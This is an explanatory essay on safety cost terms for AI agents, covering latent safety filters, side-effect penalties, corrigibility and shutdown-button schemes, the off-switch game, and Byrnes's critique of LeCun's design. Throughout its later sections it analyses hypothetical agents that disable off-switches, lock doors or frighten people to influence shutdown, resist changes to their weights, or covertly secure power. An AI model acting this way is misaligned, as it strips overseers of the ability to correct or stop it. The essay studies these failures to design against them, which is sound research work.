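A frozen classifier covers only the kinds of failure that somebody labelled. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user give the robot a photograph of what it should avoid, such as chocolates lying in one corner of a table. The filter compares the latent state with the encoded photograph and counts the state as a failure if the two are similar enough.

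But a photograph doesn't show which feature the user objects to, which could be the corner, the number of chocolates or the position of the arm. Agrawal and colleagues determine which features matter during training, when a network learns to measure similarity from labelled pairs of images. The labels depend only on where the objects are, so the filter ignores everything else. With this network, the safety policy kept a simulated car out of the forbidden area from 92 per cent of starting states, compared with 84 per cent without it.

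The researchers set the similarity threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that calibrates it on examples held back from training. For the car, they chose a threshold that should recognise at least 99.5 per cent of the states that people would count as the same failure. The guarantee covers only this recognition step, not V or the safety policy, which are learned approximations.

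In simulation, the flexible filter did about as well as a filter trained for one fixed obstacle, which kept the car safe in 91 per cent of starting states. In a test on a real table, Agrawal and colleagues gave the flexible filter a photograph of a region between two of those covered by three fixed filters. It recognised the new region as unsafe, and none of the fixed filters did. The flexible filter is still unreliable for photographs unlike anything in the world model's training data.

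### What the camera can't show

Correct labels are not enough if the robot's sensors miss what the labels depend on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The rule was to keep the wax below 72°C, and an infrared camera supplied the labels. A filter that used both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one that used only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

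A routine accuracy check might have missed this weakness, because a simple classifier reading the encoded camera images was right 87 per cent of the time. That figure was high mostly because the wax was safe in most images. With safe and unsafe images weighted equally, accuracy was 63 per cent. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about the label. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the ordinary images scored 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80.

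Their remedy uses the infrared camera only in training. The world model receives ordinary images but must also predict infrared images, which seems to teach it that lifting the pan cools the wax. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures, since it still couldn't measure the wax's temperature.

In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could record a spill but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle contained rice. The camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20 per cent for more than half of the 50 movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

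Kim and colleagues then lowered the risk threshold at which the filter intervenes, to 2 per cent for the camera-only model and 24 per cent for the one with touch. Both robots spilled in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch completed the movement in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only robot in 18 per cent. Calibration can make up for a missing sensor in preventing spills, but the filter then blocks many safe movements.

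### Learned costs for language models

Learned costs have also been used to train language models. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), people judged which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmless. The helpfulness judgments were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgments to train a separate cost model. The language model was then trained to earn more reward, while an adjustable Lagrange multiplier kept the average cost below a limit.

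An agent that uses software tools can do harm through a series of actions that each look routine. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. The paper's guardrail predicts the latent state that each proposed action would produce and scores it for immediate hazard and for accumulating risk. Hazardous actions get a label of 1, and the labels of the steps before them shrink with distance from the hazardous action. If the agent creates the public link at step 5 and the decay setting is 2, steps 4, 3 and 2 get labels of 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

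The guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action in 96 per cent of the long trajectories that contained one. In a live test, it reached a safety rate of 73 per cent and preserved 90 per cent of the agent's usefulness. But the shrinking labels also penalise harmless steps. After finding the file, the agent can still decide not to share it, so V would remain positive. The label, however, already marks the step as risky.

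*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), applies the value function V to agents that read and write text. The aim is a guardrail that corrects a dangerous action instead of just blocking it, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car may cause the crash that the refusal was meant to prevent. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters to estimate V from a written description of the scene. They trained it on outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than labels assigned to text.

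When the guardrail steered a simulated car itself, it reached the goal in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A version with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85 per cent and failed in 13 per cent. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and given no special training, failed in 59 per cent. But the guardrail was overconfident, flagging as dangerous only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car.

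When used as a filter over other language models, the guardrail raised their success rates at driving. Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that only checked whether the next action would cause a crash. It helped much less, even with a strong recovery policy, because it raised the alarm too late to steer away.

In a shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under 50 dollars. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was built from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to separate these results confidently. In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver. The failure rate fell from 55 to 25 per cent for one driver, but only from 68 to 57 per cent for another that responded only to urgent advice. The method also needs a simulator that reports harmful outcomes reliably,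 which doesn't exist for many kinds of software agent.

### Demonstrations by experts

If experts keep passing up lower-cost ways to do a task, there may be a rule against them. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to recover such a rule from recorded demonstrations. It uses these demonstrations and the task cost, which most methods assume is known. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one possible output, a network that gives each trajectory a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Training adjusts the network to make the experts' behaviour as likely as possible.

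*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes constraint inference as a loop. The algorithm trains a policy to do the task as well as it can under the current constraint, then adjusts the constraint to better explain the demonstrations. It repeats these steps until the policy behaves like the experts.

In a hypothetical example, a robot watches people carry hot soup through a living room. They can go across the rug at a cost of 1, past the sofa at 2, round the table at 3 or through the hall at 5. Everybody goes round the table. A common assumption is that experts choose among the permitted routes with probabilities proportional to exp(−cost), so they take lower-cost routes more often. The table below shows how well various rules explain the robot's observations.

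| Forbidden routes | Probability of going round the table | What the robot does if that way is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | Crosses the rug |
| Rug | 26% | Passes the sofa |
| Rug and sofa | 88% | Takes the hall |
| Rug, sofa and hall | 100% | Stays where it is |

The last rule makes the demonstrations most likely, but there is no real evidence that the hall is forbidden, since people may have avoided it only because it is longer. An algorithm that only maximized likelihood would forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. The usual goal is therefore to find the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well, which here bans only the rug and the sofa.

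Neither learning the smallest set of constraints nor forbidding everything unfamiliar is safe in every house. If a baby sleeps in the hall, a robot with the smallest set may wake it. A robot that forbids everything unfamiliar stops delivering the soup whenever somebody leaves a chair by the table. The ban on the rug is also ambiguous. People may want to protect the rug from soup, in which case the rule should apply in every room, or they may be avoiding a loose floorboard under it, in which case the rule should apply only in this room.

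More varied demonstrations help show what is allowed. If somebody who wants to fetch a coat carries soup through the hall, carrying soup there is evidently allowed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that uses experts with different goals who share one constraint. The method permits only behaviour whose average features, such as time spent near people, are a mixture of the experts' averages. If time near people is the only feature and the experts spent between two and six seconds near people per errand, four seconds is acceptable, but zero counts as a violation because it is outside that range.

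If the task cost is also unknown, the constraint is harder to identify, because the experts may avoid the rug only because they dislike it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraints can produce the same behaviour. Its method assumes a known reward and learns a single constraint. The paper also predicts that poor demonstrations would produce a different constraint that makes the poor behaviour look optimal. For example, a person who habitually takes the long way would teach the robot that the short way is forbidden.

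*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a constraint hides how much an expert values an action. The expert has two actions and may take the second at most 75 per cent of the time. With a reward of 0 for the first action and 2 for the second, the expert would choose the second 88 per cent of the time if there were no limit, but stops at 75. Any larger reward for the second action leads to the same 75 per cent, so the demonstrations don't show how large the reward is. Watching experts obey a rule therefore doesn't tell a designer how high the penalty in a guardrail term must be to hold for a more tempting task.

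Demonstrations may also depend on circumstances that the learner can't see. The clumsy policy in the Skittles experiment learned from 100 demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end. Nothing spilled, because Nakamura and colleagues had sealed the opening on the inside. A constraint learned from those recordings would allow a movement that empties an open bag.

In the block-pulling experiment, Seo and colleagues also tried a filter that was trained only on successful runs and treated everything unfamiliar as unsafe. It failed in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the filter trained on both successes and failures. Examples of failure seem to contain information that even many successful examples lack.

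### Instructions in ordinary language

Most people would find it easier to tell a robot the rule. Software can translate a written rule into a formula or code, which then checks each plan. Lin and colleagues mention guardrails for language-model agents that turn safety requirements into executable checks on actions, and one that checks whole trajectories against temporal rules derived from a written policy. Apart from training the translator, this method may involve no learning, and people can read the formula before relying on it.

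A constraint given in language needs careful reading because it can have more than one meaning. The instruction "don't leave a pan on the stove unattended" could mean that somebody must be in the kitchen whenever a pan is on the stove. It could also mean that nobody may leave the pan alone for more than five minutes. Under the first reading, a robot that is alone in the house can't leave the kitchen to fetch salt from the pantry while the soup cooks. Both readings leave open whether the robot or a toddler counts as somebody.

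Terms in the formula such as "pan on the stove" and "somebody in the kitchen" also need detectors. According to Nakamura and colleagues, constraints specified in language or temporal logic have so far been limited to what engineers can express with hand-designed tests on known state variables. Translating a rule about spills into a formula gives the rule's structure, but the system still needs labelled images to learn what counts as a spill.

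A designer can have a language model score actions against the instruction, without a formula. A smaller network can then be trained to predict those scores or to choose actions that score highly. Pandya and colleagues tried a version of this for driving, in which a language model scored proposed actions on whether they would keep the car safe and a policy learned to choose high-scoring ones. The policy failed in 56 per cent of runs. When the scores came from an ideal filter with access to the car's true position, the same kind of training produced a policy that failed in 16 per cent. The language model's scoring mistakes therefore account for most of the failures. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the trained network would still learn the ones that remain.

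### Whether a frozen term is still hard-wired

Freezing a classifier after training it on labels addresses the concern that it would bring back the fine-tuning LeCun wanted to replace with a hard-wired cost. The agent's experience then can't weaken the classifier, users can't use rewards to teach the agent to ignore it, and inspectors can test the exact network in use. Hand-written rules about distances also need trained detectors, as do LeCun's own terms for human pain and joy.

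Freezing a classifier makes the constraint permanent, but it also preserves the classifier's mistakes. These are harder to spot than a mistake in a written rule, such as a force limit of 12 newtons, which anyone can read and object is too high. People can only test a classifier on examples, and a planner will search through far more states than they can test. Freezing the classifier also doesn't protect its input, because an encoder that keeps learning can change what the latent numbers mean.

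The latent safety filters have two trained parts, which raises a further difficulty. The classifier ℓ depends on what counts as a spill, so a designer could reasonably freeze it. V depends on what the robot can do and how objects move, so it has to change when the robot gets a new gripper or handles a new kind of bag. In LeCun's architecture, V would belong with the critic, which stays trainable. Yet in the toppling blocks experiment, V gave a warning 14 steps before the classifier did, so much of the protection would come from a part that isn't hard-wired. Wang and colleagues add that a policy trained on predicted futures can keep the world model's biases even when it no longer uses the model.

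Agrawal and colleagues' filter blurs the distinction in another way. The user can change the constraint by replacing the photograph, for example when chocolates belong in a different corner, while the networks stay frozen. But anyone who can replace the photograph can do this, so a designer would need separate terms for rules that no user may change.

Freezing the classifier also affects how a manufacturer can fix mistakes. The failure with M&Ms probably requires a better world model, which can learn about stiffer bags without any change to the classifier. The overheated wax requires another sensor or different training of the world model, and relabelling the images would help little. But if the classifier is wrong, for example because nobody labelled a spill of clear liquid, the manufacturer has to replace it. Freezing therefore prevents the agent from changing the cost term, but whoever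 controls the updates still can.

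## Costs for side effects and for resisting human oversight

Every guardrail term so far requires someone to specify what the robot must avoid, in a formula, a label or a photograph. But a household robot can do damage in more ways than anyone will think to list. It might break a vase, wash a letter left in a pocket or shut the cat in the pantry. Some researchers have therefore tried to write a cost for the agent's whole influence on its surroundings. Others have focused on one kind of influence, the agent's power to stop people from switching it off or correcting it.

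### Penalties for side effects

Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route from the kitchen to the living room. If the task cost measures only time, the robot knocks the vase over. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty for impact. Written as a cost, their formula is

total = task cost + β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state the robot's action leads to, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state to compare it with. The deviation d measures the difference between them, and β is the weight on d.

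A hard constraint against irreversible actions would work badly here, because it would stop the robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the robot would break the eggs but wouldn't break a vase just to save a few seconds, though it still would if the errand were urgent enough.

An obvious way to measure deviation is to ask whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the rest are free. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the robot has put out of reach:

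d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if distant states count for less. With two vases, each intact or broken, there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75. Each further vase broken adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback, which could correct the shrinking penalty for each further vase.

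Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the change in what the robot could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a list of auxiliary goals that the robot never has to pursue:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. For the robot and the vase, the values might be as follows:

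| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Knock the vase over | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the windowsill | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Flowers in the vase | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot on its charger | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Knocking the vase over has a penalty of 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and going round it has a penalty of 1. Turner and colleagues divide each penalty by the total for doing nothing, here 20, so that the units of the goals don't matter, and then multiply by a weight λ. If the task cost is 1 for the direct route and 1.2 for the detour, the robot takes the detour whenever λ is above 0.4. At their default λ of 0.67, the total cost is 1.37 for the direct route and 1.23 for the detour.

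The auxiliary goals don't need to mention vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough in one of their test worlds. Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, including whatever the designer wanted but failed to specify.

### Choosing a baseline

If a side-effect cost uses the starting state as its baseline, it can penalize the robot for changes the robot didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the room can't return to its starting state, and the robot is penalized. A cost meant to limit the robot's influence therefore gives it a reason to interfere by taking the sushi away before the customer can eat it.

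If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, this incentive disappears, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that will otherwise drop it. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and adds a penalty at every step. The robot can do best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting its reward and then putting the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

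The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The robot is then penalized once for moving the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the planner has to predict what follows the action and what follows doing nothing, and compare the two over a longer period.

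The size of the penalty can depend heavily on what the robot's action is compared with. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary goal that gives one point for each step the robot stays switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the robot disables its off-switch two steps before a shutdown, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because a robot that waited could still disable the switch at the next step. Comparing with the shutdown itself gives a penalty of 250.

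Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. A car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so spilling coffee over the seats doesn't count as a side effect when compared with the crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that following the road would be a better baseline, but that it is hard to define such a default for every task.

### Tests in gridworlds

Both groups ran their main tests in gridworlds, small maps of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 for the unwanted outcome to 1 for the best one. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the dish alone. Adding the relative reachability penalty lowered the score to 0 with the starting state as baseline and raised it to nearly 1 with either inaction baseline. In another world, an agent that took the shortest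 path to the goal pushed a box into a corner and could not get it out. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with every baseline. These are best-case results, since the experimenters chose the best of eight weights for each penalty in each world.

Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent in five worlds would trap a box, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. Their full method, which used a planner with an exact model of the world, passed all five. A version without a model passed four but disabled the off-switch because it compared only one step ahead. Relative reachability with its original settings failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expect that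 it would pass with their baseline and absolute differences, so the results are stronger evidence for those design choices than for using goals instead of states.

When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal and made the penalty larger than the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal methods to adjust λ while the system runs, replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scoring functions, and derives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This could remove some of the guesswork in choosing λ, though a limit on the rate still allows occasional accidents.

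A planner like LeCun's could compute these penalties from predicted states by running its world model twice, once with the proposed action and once with no action, and comparing the results. Both penalties have usable gradients if trained networks supply the values of R or Q. Relative reachability needs a network that estimates whether the robot can get from any state to any other, and the exact average over all states is impractical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility needs much less computation because it uses only one value network for each auxiliary goal.

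In either case, the designer can fix the formula and the auxiliary goals, but most of what the formula measures has to come from trained networks. These networks are more like the trainable critic than the fixed intrinsic cost. If the latent state leaves out the vase, the two predictions will be identical and the penalty will be zero.

### What a shutdown should cost

Turner and colleagues' formula uses the absolute value of the change in an agent's abilities, so it penalises gains as well as losses. This matters for shutdown because a robot that avoids being switched off keeps almost all the abilities it would otherwise lose, which counts as a gain. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the off-switch when penalised only for losses, but not when penalised for changes in either direction. The exception was a losses-only penalty that measured only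 whether the baseline was still reachable, which did not lead agents to disable the switch. Penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Their test case is a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any other agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its job as normal.

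A fixed cost for being shut down can't easily meet these conditions. Suppose the robot expects a total cost of 10 if it finishes its errand, and there is an even chance that somebody presses the button first. It can lock the door, which reduces this chance to 10 per cent, or frighten people, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either adds 1 to the cost of the errand if nobody presses the button. The expected totals are:

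| Cost of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Lock the door | Frighten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 12.9 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 10.1 | 2.9 |

The robot locks the door if its shutdown cost is 30, and frightens people into switching it off if the cost is 2. It leaves the button alone only if the cost is between 9.75 and 12.25. This range changes with the errand and narrows as the cost of manipulation falls. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the agent the goal of being shut down, so that it shuts itself down if it gains access to its own button. The paper argues that the danger of such an agent manipulating people into switching it off is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest.

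A designer could instead penalise locking the door, deceiving people and every other known way of interfering with the button. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of this, since the agent still gains by avoiding shutdown and will look for a way that the penalties don't cover. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A penalty for locking the door may still be useful for a robot with few other options, but it becomes less reliable as the planner gets better at finding alternatives.

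Correcting a mistaken goal raises the same issue. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post on the 2022 design, notes that people can change the agent's motivations only through the configurator. If the world model predicts that someone is about to change the weights, and that the agent's actions after the change will score badly under the current weights, the planner has an incentive to prevent the change.

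### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, starts from an AI that people can destroy with explosives if it turns against them. A capable AI might try to seize the detonator, so he asks whether it could be made indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues apply a version of this idea to the shutdown button. When somebody presses it, the agent receives its ordinary shutdown payoff plus a correction:

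f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

U_N is the payoff for carrying on, U_S is the payoff for shutting down properly, and a is the action the agent took before it learned whether anyone had pressed the button. The correction makes the expected payoff the same whether or not the button is pressed. In the errand example, it sets the expected cost of shutdown to 10, or to 4 if tomorrow's errand has an expected cost of 4. The agent therefore won't accept any extra cost to change the chance of a press. After a press it still shuts down, because the correction is then a constant and doesn't affect which final action is best.

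But the agent also won't give up anything to keep its shutdown system working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines respond to the shutdown button takes a little extra work. If the agent skips this work, the expected shutdown payoff falls, but the correction rises to compensate. The agent therefore skips it, however dangerous it would be if the machines kept running.

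Indifference can also encourage what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the average payoff without a press is 10. The correction raises the average payoff after a press to match, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

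*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later reported agents that behaved corrigibly in several simulated toy universes, and proved the result for a broader class of universes that meet certain constraints. The proof is useful, but a designer would have to show that a real house meets those constraints.

For LeCun's agent, the correction would have to be calculated from predictions, not set as a fixed number in the intrinsic cost. The planner would have to predict the future with and without a button press, and the critic would have to estimate the remaining cost in each case. The result is differentiable if both networks are. But an error in the critic can restore the incentive that the correction was supposed to remove. In the errand example, if the critic values the shutdown at 9 instead of 10, frightening people becomes the lowest-cost option. The designer also has to specify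 what a proper shutdown is, because a robot that obeys the button by cutting its power while holding a hot pan will probably drop it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to give the robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot can carry out an action without asking, which is worth U to the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain about U.

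Suppose the robot is deciding whether to polish an antique table. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that polishing is worth 10 to the owner and a 40 per cent chance that it ruins the finish, at −10. Polishing without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 on average, because the owner's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and a rational owner will permit the polishing only when it is worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, asking first is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

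If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot asks only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that polishing is good, it asks only if e is below 5 per cent. In this example, the robot defers as long as the owner is wrong less often than the robot would be. People sometimes want a robot to behave this way. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a wrongly confident robot will also override a sensible adult.

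*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, and finds that the robot can then have new reasons to disable the switch. For example, if the owner can't see that the table is already scratched, the robot may expect the owner to forbid a useful repair.

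The game is hard to reconcile with an immutable intrinsic cost. A robot that treats its hard-wired cost as an exact measure of what people want has no uncertainty about their preferences, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. To use the idea, a designer would have to fix only the aim of serving the human's utility and let the robot learn what that utility is. The robot would need to learn a distribution over possible utilities and a model of how people decide. If that model is smooth, the planner could average over utilities drawn from the distribution and differentiate the average. It can choose between acting, asking and switching off by evaluating each option.

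Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about goals doesn't protect against a mistake in the fixed aim. In their example, an agent must maximise people's internal satisfaction and learns what provides it. It might discover that drugs work well, and would then resist being switched off, because people on drugs report the satisfaction it was built to produce.

### Five ordered objectives

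Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids relying on the robot's uncertainty by rewarding deference directly. His agent has five objectives, in order of importance:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects, using a version of attainable utility preservation.
5. Be useful.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but his proofs use a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. This sum would therefore fit into LeCun's cost once the signs are reversed. The gaps can enforce an order of priority because the usefulness term is bounded above and below, much as capping the slope of the task term kept the van within its speed limit.

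For example, suppose usefulness runs from −10 to 10 and the smallest possible side-effect penalty above zero is 0.1. The weights 315, 204, 203, 201 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent scores −1 on the first objective if it acts without approval and +1 if it waits, so waiting gains 2 × 315 = 630 points. Waiting could lose at most 406 points on truth, 201 on side effects and 20 on usefulness, a total of 627, so it is always better. For similar reasons, the best policy never lies and never causes an avoidable side effect.

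The weight for side effects has to exceed 20 divided by the smallest nonzero penalty, so here it has to exceed 200. Nayebi assumes that the penalty can take only finitely many values, so a smallest one exists. But a penalty computed by a neural network varies continuously. If it can be as small as a millionth, the weight has to exceed 20 million, and if it can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite weight is enough.

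Obedience also doesn't make the agent beneficial. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including actions that are worse than shutting down. His proof of benefit assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the proposed action is expected to be worse than a shutdown, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. These assumptions are hard to meet when, for example, the overseer is a tired parent whose robot asks for approval at every step.

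Nayebi extends the proof to learned objectives and imperfect planning. For a single decision, the upper bound on the chance of a violation is proportional to the size of the errors and inversely proportional to the safety margins. In the example, the margin for waiting is only 630 − 627 = 3 points. An error of 0.1 in a total score that can run to several hundred would allow up to a 13 per cent chance of acting without approval. Wider gaps between the weights help, but a larger weight magnifies any error in the objective it multiplies.

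The proof for a series of decisions is much weaker, because later rewards can outweigh the margin at the present step. Nayebi's conditions require a discount factor below a half, and he gives a third as the limit in one case. Even that looks too high, since raising the weight for side effects forces up the three weights above it. With those higher weights, the factor has to be below about a tenth, so that a reward one step ahead counts for less than a tenth of a reward now. Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when the factor is higher than his conditions allow, but clipping the total would also shrink the safety margins.

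The same paper proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. Nayebi does give an efficient test, based on repeated simulation, for violations within a limited number of steps. The test in the proof accepts an agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter, so a real safety check would need a far stricter threshold.

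A planner could compute the switch and side-effect terms from predicted states, and these terms could have usable gradients. Nayebi defines waiting for approval and telling the truth as yes-or-no conditions, so a planner would have to compare the options one by one. The agent would have to learn to estimate whether the switch still works, whether its messages are true and how its actions affect the auxiliary goals. Nayebi regards learning these estimates accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem, and suggests existing signals that developers could use for language models. His paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be when an agent chooses plans that score well on them.

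## Costs meant to make an agent care about people

Most of these oversight schemes make an agent defer to people without making it care about them. In his position paper, LeCun hopes to make it care as well, through an intrinsic cost that includes social drives such as discomfort at human pain and pleasure in human joy and praise. If these drives worked, a robot might avoid hurting people even in ways its designers hadn't thought to list.

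Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the non-social drives in LeCun's design would give an agent reasons to escape human control. He also argues that nobody knows how to write social terms in the cost that would reliably prevent this. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what powerful AI will look like, and has spent years studying what to put in the cost.

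### Hunger, pain and curiosity

A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to secure its electricity supply. If it predicts that its owners may not want to recharge it, it can sweet-talk them or find a way to recharge without asking. A robot that avoids damage has a similar reason to stay out of reach of anyone who might damage it. A curious robot seeks new experiences that its owners may not offer. All three would do better with more control over their situation and less interference from people.

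This is a case of *instrumental convergence*, in which agents with very different goals tend to need the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing changes to their goals. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

Suppose a flat battery costs the household robot 100, and its owner forgets to charge it one week in twenty. The expected cost is 5 a week, so the robot will hide a spare charging cable if it can do so at a cost of 1. If the owner forgets only one week in 200, the expected cost is 0.5 and the robot won't hide the cable. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how reliable people are and on the cost to the robot of doing without them, which will be lower for more capable robots.

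This part of the critique doesn't depend on how one reads the paper, since LeCun names all three drives and a battery gauge is easy to connect to a cost. But it assumes that the agent can look far enough ahead. A robot that plans twenty movements ahead can't foresee a week without charging, so the incentive would have to come from the critic, and a critic that has learned only about picking up cups won't provide it.

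Byrnes suspects that an agent needs curiosity to learn at all, so removing the three drives might leave it unable to learn. Even without them, a useful task such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. He also does not think that treating the agent well would be enough, because a sociopath also feels hunger, pain and curiosity, and may return kindness only while it serves their interests.

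LeCun has long answered fears of an AI takeover by arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. He thinks people want power over others because evolution gave that drive to a social species, and that engineers can leave it out of a machine. He may well be right about the drive, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on it, because the robot hides the cable only to keep its battery charged. LeCun's list also includes a cost that is low when the agent visibly affects the world, which is closer to a built-in preference for influence than anything Byrnes mentions.

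The distinction still affects how far an agent would go. A robot whose only goal is a charged battery gains nothing more once its supply is secure, but a craving for power may have no limit, and curiosity has no obvious limit either.

Another way to restrain such incentives is to make the agent risk-averse, so that it prefers a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed this, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Byrnes objected that a risk-averse agent could also give people pleasing but useless advice, if that guaranteed payment and honest advice might be rejected.

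### A score for kindness

LeCun describes the social drives in a few phrases and gives no formula. Byrnes therefore had to guess at a design, and invited LeCun to correct him. In his reconstruction, an early version of the robot moves about at random and records video. Online workers then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby feeling joy?
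- Is the robot in human company?
- Is somebody praising it?
- Is anybody in pain?

The developers combine the answers into one score using a weighted average in which pain counts against the robot. They train a network to predict this score from any video frame, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

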